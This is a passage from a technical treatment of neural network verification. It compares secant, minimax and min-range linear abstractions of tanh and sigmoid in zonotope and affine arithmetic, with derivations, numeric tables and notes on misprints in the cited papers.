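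They suggest finding the optimum with the Remez algorithm, but say it takes considerable effort. For a line, the algorithm starts from three guessed points and solves three linear equations for the α, β and E that make the errors there E, −E and E. It then searches for the extremes of the new line's error, moves the points there and repeats both steps until the largest absolute error equals |E|.

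Several verifiers keep the secant slope. Wu and colleagues use it for tanh. Ayers and colleagues, who set out to find the parallelogram of smallest area, extend it from convex functions to the sigmoid. Koller and colleagues also use it, and they claim and prove only that its error on an S-shaped function is never larger than that of DeepZ's slope.

For tanh and sigmoid, DeepZ uses the slope min(f′(l), f′(u)) to keep the output range exact, not to minimize the error term γ. Trapiello and colleagues state in their Lemma 2 that this slope also minimizes γ. That is false for tanh on [−1, 1], where even the secant slope gives a smaller error. The lemma's claim about ReLU is correct.

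### The tangent construction for tanh

The optimum for tanh doesn't need the Remez algorithm. It takes one equation in one unknown.

Assume l < 0 < u and u ≥ |l|, so that the interval reaches at least as far to the right of zero as to the left. Draw a line from the right endpoint (u, tanh u) that touches the curve at some point d < 0. To find d, consider the tangent at a point x < 0 and extend it to u. Its height there exceeds tanh(u) by

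g(x) = f′(x)(u − x) − (f(u) − f(x)), with f = tanh

and d is the point where g(d) = 0. There is exactly one. The derivative g′(x) = f″(x)(u − x) is positive for x < 0, so g only rises. At x = 0 its value is u − tanh(u), which is positive. At x = −u its value is 2(u·f′(u) − tanh(u)), which is negative because tanh is concave to the right of zero. So d lies between −u and 0.

**If d lies in [l, u], the slope of the tangent at d, α = f′(d), is optimal.** The residual has the same value at d and u because the tangent at d meets the curve again at u. It has a minimum at d, rises to a maximum at −d, then falls until u. The residual is odd because tanh is odd (tanh(−x) = −tanh(x)), so its value at −d is the negative of its value at d. The errors at d, −d and u are therefore −γ, γ and −γ, as the criterion requires.

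The left endpoint still needs checking. From l to d the residual falls, so r(l) could in principle be above the maximum at −d. But |l| lies between −d and u, where the residual stays between −γ and γ, and r(l) = −r(|l|) must stay in the same range. The best line therefore passes through the origin, with

α = 1 − tanh²(d), β = 0, γ = αu − tanh(u)

**If d lies to the left of l, the secant slope is optimal.** In that case g(l) > 0, so the tangent at l passes above the right endpoint and is steeper than the chord. With the secant slope, the residual therefore rises from a minimum at l to a single maximum, then falls to an equal minimum at u. This is the case in which Rump and Kashiwagi find one stationary point and call the secant slope optimal. If d = l, the tangent and the chord are the same line, so the best slope doesn't jump between the two cases.

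In both cases, the chosen slope is that of the steepest chord from (u, tanh u) to another point of the curve on the interval. The slope of such a chord increases as its left end moves from −u to d and decreases after that. The secant's left end is always at l, so the secant is too shallow whenever l is to the left of d.

If |l| > u, the optimum for tanh on [l, u] has the same α and γ as on the reflected interval [−u, −l], and β has the opposite sign. Equivalently, the line starts from (l, tanh l) and touches the curve to the right of zero.

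The argument uses only that tanh is odd, smooth and S-shaped, so it also applies to erf. The result for the sigmoid follows from σ(x) = ½ + ½tanh(x/2). If (α, β, γ) is optimal for tanh on [l/2, u/2], then (α/4, (1 + β)/2, γ/2) is optimal for the sigmoid on [l, u].

### Finding the tangent point

Because g only rises to the left of zero, bisection finds d reliably:

1. If |l| > u, replace [l, u] by [−u, −l] and remember to reverse the sign of β at the end.
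2. Compute g(l). If it is zero or positive, use the secant slope and stop.
3. Otherwise d lies between l and 0. Compute g at the midpoint, keep the right half if g is negative there and the left half if it is positive, and repeat.

On [−1, 2], g(−1) = −0.466, so the tangent point is inside the interval. The midpoints −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875 give g = 0.540, 0.041 and −0.217, so d is between −0.875 and −0.75. After 20 halvings, the bracket is about one millionth wide and d is about −0.7699.

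The abstraction is still sound with an inexact d as long as the verifier recomputes β and γ from the residual for the slope it uses. The shortcut γ = αu − tanh(u) is valid only at the exact tangent slope. The loss of accuracy is also small. Changing α by a small amount h changes γ by at most h(u − l)/2, so a slope that is wrong by 10⁻⁶ on an interval of width 3 adds at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the error.

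Functions without this symmetry need the more general search over slopes, which is guided by where the residual reaches its maximum and minimum. Each step of that search requires finding M and m again, whereas a step of the tangent method takes one evaluation of tanh.

### The same optimum from the convex hull

Jordan and Dimakis give a geometric argument that works for any continuous function. The convex hull of the curve is the smallest convex region that contains it. Any parallelogram that contains the curve also contains the hull, because parallelograms are convex, so its vertical sides must be at least as long as the hull's greatest vertical height. Where the hull is tallest, two parallel lines can touch it from above and below without crossing it. These lines form the top and bottom of a parallelogram whose vertical sides are exactly that long, so the smallest γ is half the hull's greatest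 height.

For tanh on an interval that extends well to both sides of zero, the upper edge of the hull follows a straight line from (l, tanh l) until it touches the curve tangentially to the right of zero, then follows the curve. The lower edge follows the curve from l, then a tangent line to (u, tanh u). Jordan and Dimakis find both tangent points numerically, enlarge the parallelogram to cover the numerical error, and compare the hull's height at four candidate points. Because tanh is symmetric, only the tangent from the endpoint farther from zero is needed to determine the slope.

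Their appendix contains two misprints that affect implementations. The formula for the straight part of the lower edge has l where it should have u, and the list of candidate points swaps the slopes of the two straight lines. In their example, tanh on [−2, 3], the hull's greatest height is 0.645, at x = 0.970. The printed list omits this point, so the greatest height it gives is 0.631, which is too small for any parallelogram that contains the curve.

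### The size of the improvement

On [−1, 1], the tangent from (1, 0.7616) touches the curve at d = −0.458 and has slope 0.8162. The error term is γ = 0.8162 − 0.7616 = 0.0546, a third less than the secant's 0.0817. Because the interval is symmetric, the error is largest in magnitude at four points, −1, −0.458, 0.458 and 1.

On [−1, 2] the slope is 0.5816, and γ = 2 × 0.5816 − 0.9640 = 0.199. The errors are −0.199 at −0.770, 0.199 at 0.770 and −0.199 at 2, and the error at the left endpoint is a harmless −0.180. The secant's 0.204 was already within 3% of the optimum. The same calculation for other intervals gives:

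| Interval | Secant α | Secant γ | Best α | Best γ | Reduction in γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.762 | 0.0817 | 0.816 | 0.0546 | 33% |
| [−2, 2] | 0.482 | 0.2825 | 0.582 | 0.1991 | 30% |
| [−2, 3] | 0.392 | 0.3704 | 0.439 | 0.3226 | 13% |
| [−1, 2] | 0.575 | 0.2040 | 0.582 | 0.1991 | 2% |
| [−0.5, 2] | 0.570 | 0.1923 | 0.570 | 0.1923 | none |
| [0, 2] | 0.482 | 0.1413 | 0.482 | 0.1413 | none |

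The secant slope's error term exceeds the smallest possible one by the most when the interval is symmetric. The two are equal once the shorter side, |l|, is no longer than |d|, which is 0.46 for u = 1, 0.77 for u = 2 and 0.97 for u = 3.

The rows for [−2, 2] and [−1, 2] have the same best slope and the same best error because d depends only on u. For u = 2, every l between −2 and −0.770 gives γ = 0.199. Raising the neuron's lower input bound l within that range narrows the parallelogram but doesn't shrink the coefficient of the error symbol.

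### How the error shrinks with the interval

Let w = u − l be the width of the interval. For a twice-differentiable function, the gap between the curve and its chord at a point x is ½|f″(η)|(x − l)(u − x) for some η in the interval. The product (x − l)(u − x) is at most w²/4, so the gap is at most max|f″|·w²/8. If f is convex or concave, the best line halves this gap:

γ ≤ max|f″|·w²/16

For tanh, |f″| is at most 4/(3√3), about 0.770, so γ ≤ 0.0481w². The bound is fairly tight where the curvature is nearly constant. On [0.5, 1], the bound is 0.0120 and the true minimum is 0.0116. Halving the interval to [0.5, 0.75] reduces the minimum to 0.0030, about a quarter of that.

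The bound also holds when the curvature changes sign, although the chord argument no longer proves it. *YalAA* (Kiel, 2012), an affine-arithmetic library, handles such functions with a line through two points of the curve, w/(2√2) to either side of the interval's midpoint. These positions are the Chebyshev nodes, which minimize the largest product of the distances from any point in the interval to the two nodes. That product is at most w²/8, compared with w²/4 for the interval's endpoints, so the line's error is at most max|f″|·w²/16, and the minimax error can't be larger.

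Kiel's method needs only a bound on the second derivative, but the resulting error term is loose. On [−1, 1] the formula gives 0.192 for tanh, about 3.5 times the optimum, even though the line is never more than 0.0995 from the curve.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo require this quadratic shrinkage for affine approximations of any smooth function. Interval arithmetic doesn't meet this requirement because it uses slope zero. The error for an increasing function is then (f(u) − f(l))/2, and halving a small interval only cuts it roughly in half. ReLU doesn't meet the requirement either while its kink stays inside the interval. Its smallest error is −lu/(2w), which for a given width w is largest, at w/8, when the interval is symmetric about zero.

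Tanh does better than quadratic near zero, where its second derivative vanishes. On a small interval [−r, r], tanh(x) is approximately x − x³/3. The tangent line from the right endpoint meets this cubic twice at d and once at r. Since the cubic has no x² term, its three intersections with any line add up to zero, so 2d + r = 0 and d = −r/2. The slope there is 1 − r²/4, and

γ ≈ (1 − r²/4)r − (r − r³/3) = r³/12

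On a small symmetric interval [−r, r], the smallest error for tanh is about r³/12, so halving the interval reduces the error about eightfold. The secant slope also gives a cubic error, 2r³/(9√3) or about 0.128r³, which is 54% larger. On wider intervals, the estimate r³/12 is too high because it ignores the terms beyond the cubic. At r = 0.5 it gives 0.0104 against a true minimum of 0.0092, and at r = 1 it gives 0.083 against 0.0546.

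Choosing the best slope helps much less on wide intervals. On [−10, 10], tanh is almost a step from −1 to 1, and the best line still has an error of 0.657, compared with 1 for a horizontal line.

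## The slope that keeps the output range exact

The minimax line for tanh on [−1, 2] has an error term of only 0.199, but the affine form it produces ranges over [−0.781, 1.362], while tanh itself stays between −0.762 and 0.964. Later layers then have to allow for outputs that the neuron can't produce. The min-range slope avoids this. It gives the smallest error term γ among all abstractions whose output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. For tanh and sigmoid, the formulas are

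α = min(f′(l), f′(u))

β = (f(u) + f(l) − α(u + l))/2

γ = (f(u) − f(l) − α(u − l))/2

### Why the rule works

The derivative of tanh rises until zero and falls afterwards, so on any interval [l, u] it is smallest at the endpoint farther from zero. If α equals that smallest value, the residual r(x) = f(x) − αx never decreases, because its derivative f′(x) − α is never negative. The residual's minimum m is therefore r(l), and its maximum M is r(u). Substituting these into β = (M + m)/2 and γ = (M − m)/2 gives the formulas above, and the abstraction is sound.

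The output range is exact because α is not negative. The highest value of the output form is αu + β + γ = αu + r(u) = f(u), and the lowest is αl + β − γ = αl + r(l) = f(l).

No slope steeper than min(f′(l), f′(u)) keeps the output range exact. For any α ≥ 0, the highest output is αu + M, where M is the maximum of the residual f(x) − αx, so it equals f(u) only if the residual is largest at u. When α > f′(u), the residual is decreasing at u, so it is larger just to the left and the output range extends above f(u). Similarly, when α > f′(l), the range extends below f(l). A negative slope also extends the range above f(u), since the highest output is then at least f(u) − α(u − l). The range is therefore exact only for slopes from 0 to min(f′(l), f′(u)), and the largest of these is best because γ shrinks as α increases.

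On [−1, 2] the endpoint derivatives are 0.420 and 0.071. The rule takes the smaller one and gives β = 0.066 and γ = 0.757. For the neuron with input 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, the output form is

0.101 + 0.071ε₁ + 0.035ε₂ + 0.757ε₃

The affine form has the exact range [−0.762, 0.964], but the error symbol ε₃ accounts for 88% of the width, so the form retains little of the output's dependence on the inputs. A horizontal line with γ = 0.863 has the same range, so the min-range slope is only slightly better than interval arithmetic here. This happens whenever the curve is flat at one endpoint, however steep it is elsewhere.

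The sigmoid result follows by scaling. On [−2, 2], the rule gives α = 0.105, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.171, while the smallest possible γ is 0.027.

Rump and Kashiwagi point out that if f has a maximum or minimum inside the interval, only slope zero keeps the range exact. For example, sine on [0, 2] peaks at x ≈ 1.571. ReLU on an interval that crosses zero also allows only slope zero, because any positive slope takes the output form below zero at the left endpoint.

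### DeepZ's theorem and its condition

Singh and colleagues prove the rule for S-shaped functions as Theorem 3.2 of their DeepZ paper. They consider abstractions that change only the affine form of the neuron's output, and they require the new form's range to be exactly [f(l), f(u)]. Among these, they choose the one whose parallelogram has the smallest area. The area is

(f(u) − f(l) − α(u − l))(u − l)

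which is 2γ(u − l). They limit α to at most min(f′(l), f′(u)) for soundness. That limit applies only because their parallelogram's upper edge passes through (u, f(u)) and its lower edge through (l, f(l)). Once the edges can move, steeper parallelograms are sound as well, and many have a smaller area.

The condition is easy to miss because Singh and colleagues' list of contributions says without qualification that their approximations minimize the area. That is true for ReLU, where they impose no condition on the range. On [−1, 2], DeepZ's ReLU approximation reaches down to −2/3, although ReLU is never negative. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such a parallelogram incomparable with the box around the same piece of curve, since the parallelogram has a smaller area but includes negative values that the box excludes. DeepZ uses the minimax slope for ReLU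 and the min-range slope for tanh and sigmoid, and the derivation gives no reason for the difference.

The printed theorem also has two misprints. One is a missing pair of brackets in the formula for the error term, which makes the factor ½ apply only to f(u). For tanh on [−1, 1], the printed formula gives 0.302 instead of 0.342, so at x = 1 the parallelogram's upper edge lies 0.039 below tanh(1). The correct version appears in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*.

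The other misprint is in the definition of "S-shaped", which has the sign of the second derivative reversed. As printed, it describes functions like sinh, which are concave to the left of zero and convex to the right. The rule fails for these because their derivative is smallest at zero. For sinh on [−1, 2], the rule gives α = 1.543, and at x = 1 the lower edge of the parallelogram is at 1.91, above sinh(1) = 1.18.

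### The same rule in affine arithmetic

Rump and Kashiwagi derive the rule for general numerical computing, with no reference to neural networks. Their lemma covers any differentiable function whose derivative on [l, u] is smallest at some point θ. They set α = f′(θ) and use the same β and γ as above. For tanh, arctan, erf and two similar functions on an interval that crosses zero, they choose θ = l if u < −l and θ = u otherwise. This makes θ the endpoint farther from zero, where the derivative is smaller, so their slope for tanh equals DeepZ's.

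Soundness follows from the mean value theorem. Since f′ is at least α everywhere, f climbs at least as fast as a line of slope α. The curve therefore stays above the line of slope α through its left endpoint and below the parallel line through its right endpoint. These lines are the lower and upper edges of the parallelogram.

For sinh, the lemma gives slope 1 because the derivative is smallest at zero, where it equals 1. (The paper prints θ = 1, but 1 is the slope and θ should be 0.) This abstraction keeps the range exact but doesn't have the smallest possible γ. A somewhat steeper line can still have its highest and lowest outputs at the endpoints, and Rump and Kashiwagi note that finding the best one requires solving a nonlinear equation. For tanh, the endpoint rule is optimal under the range condition.

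### A lemma without the condition

In Lemma 2 of their 2023 preprint, Trapiello and colleagues present the min-range formulas for tanh and sigmoid as the triple that minimizes γ among all sound abstractions. They cite DeepZ for the link between γ and the area but omit DeepZ's condition on the output range.

Without that condition the lemma fails, as the earlier secant example for tanh on [−1, 1] shows. The lemma's formulas give γ = 0.342 on that interval, compared with 0.082 for the secant and 0.055 for the minimax line. The lemma can also fail on intervals that don't cross zero, such as [0, 2], where the formulas give γ = 0.411 and the optimum is 0.141.

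Trapiello and colleagues themselves remark that the secant slope is optimal for convex and concave functions. Tanh is concave on [0, 2], so this remark contradicts Lemma 2 on that interval.

The abstraction is sound, so the error does not invalidate anything they verified with these formulas. Its β and γ are also the best possible for its slope. Only the claim of optimality is wrong, and the error leads to looser bounds. Adding DeepZ's condition on the output range would correct the lemma's statement about tanh and sigmoid.

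### What an exact range costs

For a slope α ≥ 0, the output form's half-width is α(u − l)/2 + γ. For tanh on [−1, 1], where β = 0 in every case, the four slopes compare as follows:

| Slope | α | γ | Output half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Min-range | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.762 |
| Secant | 0.762 | 0.082 | 0.843 |
| Minimax | 0.816 | 0.055 | 0.871 |

Going from the min-range to the minimax slope cuts the error term by 84% and widens the output range by 14%.

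Slopes between the min-range and minimax slopes trade a wider output range for a smaller γ. As the slope rises, γ changes at the rate (x̲ − x̄)/2, where x̲ and x̄ are the points at which the residual is smallest and largest. The half-width therefore changes at the rate (u − l + x̲ − x̄)/2. Up to the min-range slope, x̲ = l and x̄ = u, so this rate is zero and γ falls without widening the range. Beyond it, x̲ and x̄ move inward and the range widens, slowly at first. On [−1, 1], raising α from the min-range slope of 0.420 to 0.5 reduces γ by 22%, to 0.266, and increases the half-width by 0.6%, to 0.766. Above the minimax slope of 0.816, both γ and the half-width increase. If only these two quantities matter, the only slopes worth considering on this interval are those from 0.420 to 0.816.

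On small intervals, the ratio between the min-range and minimax errors approaches a constant. Write s for the secant slope and w = u − l for the width. The min-range error is then

γ = (s − α)w/2

On a short interval of width w where f″ is nearly constant with magnitude k > 0, the derivative changes by about kw, and the secant slope s is close to the derivative at the midpoint. The derivative at the flatter end is therefore about kw/2 below s, which gives a min-range error of γ ≈ kw²/4. This is about 4 times the minimax error, which is approximately kw²/16. For tanh on [0.5, 1], the two errors are 0.0447 and 0.0116, a ratio of 3.9.

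The ratio is larger around the origin, where tanh is almost straight. On [−r, r], tanh(r) ≈ r − r³/3 and the endpoint derivative is about 1 − r². The min-range error is

γ = tanh(r) − αr ≈ (r − r³/3) − (r − r³) = 2r³/3

compared with r³/12 for the minimax line, a ratio of 8. The ratio shrinks as the interval grows. It is 6.3 on [−1, 1] and about 1.5 on [−10, 10], where the min-range line is practically horizontal.

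The minimax slope's overestimate of the output range also matters less on small intervals. On a short curved stretch, the half-width of the estimated range exceeds the exact half-width by γ, or kw²/16, while the exact half-width shrinks only in proportion to w. Halving the interval therefore roughly halves the relative excess, whereas the min-range error stays about four times the minimax error.

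### Carrying an exact interval beside the affine form

A verifier can use the minimax slope and still keep the exact range of each neuron's output by storing that range separately. Rump and Kashiwagi, who credit the idea to a 1997 monograph by de Figueiredo and Stolfi, represent each quantity by a pair, an affine form and an interval that both describe it. In a neural network, this works as follows:

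1. At an affine layer, compute the new forms as usual. Also compute new intervals from the stored ones by interval arithmetic.
2. For each neuron, intersect the new interval with the range of the new form. The result is the pre-activation interval [l, u].
3. Choose α, β and γ on that interval, and store [f(l), f(u)] beside the output form.

The abstraction then has to hold only for values of the noise symbols that put the neuron's input inside [l, u]. This is enough for soundness, because every real input to the network corresponds to such values. Each layer needs one extra pass of interval arithmetic, which is little work compared with multiplying a generator matrix with many columns.

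For example, suppose one tanh neuron has the input interval [−1, 2] and a second applies tanh directly to the first one's output. With the minimax slope and no stored interval, the second neuron's input range is [−0.781, 1.362], and its smallest error term is 0.105. Storing the first neuron's exact output interval narrows that range to [−0.762, 0.964] and reduces the error term to 0.050. The min-range slope would also give the second neuron this narrower range, but the first neuron's error term would be 0.757, compared with 0.199 for the minimax slope.

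For other operations, storing the interval can make an otherwise impossible computation possible. Rump and Kashiwagi take x = 2 + ε₁, which lies in [1, 3], and compute 1/x². Affine multiplication gives x² the form 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₂, whose range [−1, 9] contains zero, so the reciprocal can't be computed from it. Interval multiplication gives [1, 9], and on that stored interval 1/x has both a min-range and a minimax line. The minimax form has a lower bound of −0.333, but the stored interval for the result is still the exact [0.111, 1].

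INTLAB, Rump's Matlab toolbox for computations with guaranteed bounds, works this way. Its two modes return the same range after a single function is applied. For arctan on [2, 4], both give [1.1071, 1.3259].

The stored interval doesn't fully compensate for the minimax form's wider range, because the result of a later subtraction can still be too wide. INTLAB's *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package* includes the example sin(x − x²) for x in [0.5, 0.6], where min-range mode gives [0.2377, 0.2475] and minimax mode gives the wider [0.2377, 0.2499]. The difference comes from x − x². The min-range slope of x² on this interval is exactly 1, so the x terms cancel and leave the exact range [0.24, 0.25]. The minimax slope is 1.1, and the form for x − x² ranges over [0.24, 0.2525]. Intersecting that range with the interval result doesn't tighten it, because interval subtraction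 uses the exact range of x² but ignores its dependence on x, and so gives [0.14, 0.35].

This example suits the min-range slope unusually well. Rump and Kashiwagi also evaluate (x − 3)⁸ in expanded form for x within 0.0001 of 4. Min-range mode gives [0.9445, 1.0627], while minimax mode gives [0.9779, 1.0257], which is less than half as wide. They conclude that neither mode is better in general.

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a version of DeepZ's ReLU step that uses box bounds kept alongside the zonotope. A short DeepZ program in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) also stores interval bounds l and u with each neuron's affine form, but these never add information that the form lacks, because the program computes both from the form at each affine layer and sets both to zero after each ReLU.

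The hybrid zonotopes of Ayers and colleagues look similar, but their purpose is to save columns in the generator matrix. They add a separate radius to each quantity and put the activation's error there instead of in a new noise symbol. This radius enlarges the set, whereas a stored interval cuts it down.

### Which tools use which slope

DeepZ's implementation of the min-range rule is part of ELINA, a public library for this kind of analysis. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), successors such as DeepPoly adopted the approximation. DeepPoly bounds each activation by two lines whose slopes can differ, and it uses the smaller endpoint derivative where a chord would cut through the curve. The survey also notes that DeepZ's rule has the practical advantage of needing no search for tangent lines. Evaluating tanh at l and u is enough to compute the formulas.

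*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* proposes the min-range line as an alternative that takes less computation than its quadratic approximations. It also suggests running several methods in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error. The min-range line is a weak candidate because a line with another slope can have a much smaller error. Trapiello and colleagues use the min-range slope for the network and the secant slope for the physical system it controls.

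Ayers and colleagues present their method as a generalization of DeepZ, but they drop DeepZ's condition that the output range stay exact. The other two groups that use the secant slope, Koller and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, drop it too. On [−1, 1], the secant slope makes the output range 11% wider than the exact one, but its error term is about a quarter as large as DeepZ's.

*Cert-RNN*, by Du, Ji and colleagues, presents a zonotope verifier for recurrent networks. These networks apply tanh at every time step, so approximation errors accumulate over the input sequence. The verifier replaces DeepZ's parallel lines for tanh with a different pair, which the *Cert-RNN* slides describe as tighter. On one network that reads images of digits as sequences, it certified perturbations that were on average 1.86 times as large as those certified by POPQORN, an earlier verifier for recurrent networks.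 That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slope, because POPQORN uses interval arithmetic and doesn't track dependencies between variables.

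## How the choice of slope changes the bound on the network's output

The minimax slope minimises the maximum approximation error at a single neuron, and the min-range slope minimises the width of that neuron's output bounds, but verification requires a tight bound on the network's output. Which slope gives the tighter network bound depends on how later weights combine the neurons, and in small examples it can be either one.

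### One hidden layer

Suppose neuron j of a single hidden layer has the input form

ẑⱼ = zⱼ₀ + zⱼ₁ε₁ + … + zⱼₙεₙ

and the network's output is y = v₁tanh(z₁) + … + vₘtanh(zₘ) + b. Replace each tanh by its abstraction (αⱼ, βⱼ, γⱼ) and collect terms. The input symbol εᵢ then has the coefficient

sᵢ = v₁α₁z₁ᵢ + … + vₘαₘzₘᵢ

and the error symbol of neuron j has the coefficient vⱼγⱼ. Half the distance between the upper and lower bounds on y is the sum of the absolute coefficients:

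half-width = |s₁| + … + |sₙ| + |v₁|γ₁ + … + |vₘ|γₘ

The terms |sᵢ| form the input part. The neurons' contributions to each sᵢ are summed before the absolute value is taken, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. The terms |vⱼ|γⱼ form the error part, where nothing cancels because each neuron has its own error symbol.

This difference favours a small γ, especially in wide layers. If the output weights have random signs, the input part grows roughly like the square root of the number of neurons, while the error part grows in proportion to it. As an extreme case, suppose 100 neurons all compute tanh(ε₁), with 54 output weights equal to 1 and 46 equal to −1, a typical imbalance for random signs. The output is 8·tanh(ε₁), which has a half-width of 6.1. The formula bounds this half-width by 8α + 100γ, which is 37.5 with the min-range slope, 14.3 with the secant slope and 12.0 with the minimax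 slope. Real neurons are not identical, but their contributions often partly cancel in this way.

### A sum and a difference

Two neurons are enough to reverse the order of the rules. Let

h₁ = tanh(0.9ε₁ + 0.1ε₂)

h₂ = tanh(0.9ε₁ − 0.1ε₂)

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so each rule gives the two neurons the same α and γ, with β = 0. In h₁ − h₂, the ε₁ terms cancel, leaving a half-width of 0.2α + 2γ. In h₁ + h₂, the ε₂ terms cancel, leaving a half-width of 1.8α + 2γ.

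| Slope | α | γ | Half-width of h₁ − h₂ | Half-width of h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (intervals) | 0 | 0.762 | 1.523 | 1.523 |
| Min-range | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.767 | 1.439 |
| Slope of tanh at 0.9 | 0.487 | 0.278 | 0.654 | 1.433 |
| Secant | 0.762 | 0.082 | 0.316 | 1.534 |
| Minimax | 0.816 | 0.055 | 0.272 | 1.578 |
| True value | | | 0.199 | 1.433 |

The true half-width of the difference is 2tanh(0.1), reached at ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 1. For the sum it is 2tanh(0.9), reached at ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 0.

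The bound on the difference tightens as γ shrinks, but for the sum, the minimax slope gives the loosest bound in the table, looser even than plain intervals. Storing exact intervals beside the affine forms would tighten the minimax bound on the sum from ±1.578 to ±1.523, but the min-range bound would still be tighter.

The minimax slope overestimates the sum by only 10%, whereas the min-range slope makes the bound on the difference almost four times too wide.

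### When a smaller error term helps

The derivative of the half-width shows when a neuron should have a steeper line. Take the corner of the input set where the sloped part of the output form is largest: εᵢ = 1 if sᵢ > 0 and εᵢ = −1 if sᵢ < 0. Let t be the distance of neuron j's input from its centre at that corner, with a positive sign if the shift raises the output and a negative sign if it lowers it. As long as no sᵢ is zero, raising αⱼ changes the half-width at the rate

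|vⱼ|·(t − (x̄ − x̲)/2)

where x̄ and x̲ are again the points at which the neuron's residual is largest and smallest. The first term comes from the input part, and the second is the rate at which γ changes.

The neuron's input interval has half-width r = (u − l)/2, so t lies between −r and r. As the slope α rises, (x̄ − x̲)/2 falls from r to −r. If the other neurons' slopes are fixed, the best α is the one at which (x̄ − x̲)/2 passes t.

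For tanh on [−1, 1], this gives three cases:

- If t = 1, every slope from zero to the min-range slope is equally good.
- If t is between 0.458 and 1, the best slope is the derivative of tanh at t.
- If t is between −1 and 0.458, the minimax slope is best.

The last case covers such a wide range of t because (x̄ − x̲)/2 jumps from 0.458 to −1 at the minimax slope. On [−1, 2], where r = 1.5, the minimax slope is best for every t between −0.615 and 0.770.

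This matches the table. In the sum, t is 0.9 for both neurons, so the best slope is the derivative of tanh at 0.9. In the difference, ε₁ cancels when both slopes change together, so t is 0.1 and the minimax slope is best.

The largest value, t = r, occurs when every input symbol that raises the output also raises the neuron's contribution to it. This happens, for example, in a network whose weights are all non-negative, where the min-range slope gives the exact output range. Interval arithmetic also gives the exact range for such a network, because each activation and each weighted sum is increasing, so the min-range slope does best in a case where tracking dependencies has no benefit.

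With many inputs, t is large only if the weights are highly coordinated. If n input symbols have equal coefficients in a neuron and the signs are random, t is typically about r/√n. For a digit image with 784 pixels, t is about r/28, well within the range where the minimax slope is best. Training coordinates weights, so this estimate can fail for a particular network, but the estimate explains why minimising γ is a sensible default for a first hidden layer.

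Choosing the slope to shrink the error term is still only a heuristic. *Cert-RNN* chooses its tanh slope this way, but acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that the best approximation is the one with the smallest output range, which may need a different slope. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but rejected this because it requires too much computation. It also rules out treating each neuron separately.

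### Choosing all the slopes of one layer together

For one hidden layer and one output, finding the slopes that minimize the half-width is a convex problem. The intervals [lⱼ, uⱼ] depend only on the network's inputs and first-layer weights, so they stay fixed as the slopes change. Each sᵢ is a linear function of the slopes α₁, …, αₘ, so |sᵢ| is convex. Each γⱼ is a convex function of αⱼ, as shown earlier, and multiplying it by |vⱼ| ≥ 0 keeps it convex. The half-width is a sum of these convex functions.

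Convexity settles a question that the table leaves open, namely whether different slopes for h₁ and h₂ could do better. The half-width of their difference is

0.9|α₁ − α₂| + 0.1(α₁ + α₂) + γ(α₁) + γ(α₂)

The half-width is convex in the slopes, and swapping α₁ and α₂ doesn't change it. Replacing both slopes by their average therefore cannot increase it, so the minimum can be found by considering only equal slopes. This makes the minimax value of 0.272 the smallest half-width that any pair of slopes can give. The same argument applies to the sum, where the best value is the exact one, 1.433.

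A robustness proof needs only one side of the range, such as a positive lower bound on the score of label A minus that of label B. This problem is convex too. With Mⱼ and mⱼ the maximum and minimum of neuron j's residual, the upper bound on y is

b + v₁α₁z₁₀ + … + vₘαₘzₘ₀ + |s₁| + … + |sₙ| + e₁ + … + eₘ

where eⱼ = vⱼMⱼ if vⱼ ≥ 0 and eⱼ = vⱼmⱼ if vⱼ < 0. Since Mⱼ is convex in αⱼ and mⱼ is concave, every eⱼ is convex. Reversing the signs of b and all the weights vⱼ turns the lower bound into the same problem.

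A larger half-width doesn't always weaken a proof, because the property may depend on only one side of the interval. *Cert-RNN* works through a small network with inputs 1 and −1, each of which can change by up to 1. Its two tanh neurons have the input intervals [−4, 0] and [1, 5], and its outputs are y₁ = tanh(z₁) and y₂ = tanh(z₂) + 1. The secant slope gives half-widths of 0.768 for y₁ and 0.191 for y₂, while the min-range slope gives the exact values, 0.500 and 0.119. The property to prove is y₂ > y₁, and both slopes give the true minimum of y₂ − y₁, 1.762, as the lower bound, because the secant slope's extra width loosens only the upper bound, which the proof doesn't use.

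The printed version of this example mistakenly leaves out the offset β, as does the paper's general formula for the output zonotope. The resulting interval for y₂, [0.988, 1.370], excludes 1.995, the value at the unperturbed input. The conclusion that the network is robust at this input still holds. If the software also omitted the offset, its certified bounds would be unsound.

Each output bound has its own best slopes. A classifier with ten labels requires nine score differences per image, so a verifier can either solve a convex problem for each difference or use one compromise set of slopes for all nine. When several outputs matter, the choice between the secant and minimax slopes can make almost no difference. For example, if h₁ and h₂ use the same slope, the total of the half-widths for h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂ is smallest at a slope of 0.786, between the secant and minimax slopes. The total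 is then 1.848, compared with 1.850 for the secant slope, 1.851 for the minimax slope and 2.206 for the min-range slope.

A single safety margin for all outputs has the same problem. Wu and colleagues evaluate three linear safety conditions on the zonotope that their quadrotor's tanh network produces. The gap between a condition's value at the estimated state and its worst value over the zonotope varied by up to a factor of 12 between conditions. Part of that variation may come from differences in the scale of the conditions' weights. In their tests, the quadrotor made two clean passages out of five with a fixed margin and five out of five with the full zonotope.

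### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, each later layer multiplies the existing coefficients by its weights and slopes and adds new error symbols. Trapiello and colleagues write this as two matrix recursions, one for the input symbols and one for the error symbols. The first step of their input recursion has a misprint, with β in place of α. The half-width of any linear combination of outputs again splits into an input part and an error part.

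Errors from early layers can now cancel, because several neurons in the next layer share them. Only the last hidden layer's errors are certain to add up in full. The same happens over time in a feedback loop, as Trapiello and colleagues show with two steps that use the same control input u₀:

x₁ = −x₀ + u₀

x₂ = −x₁ + u₀

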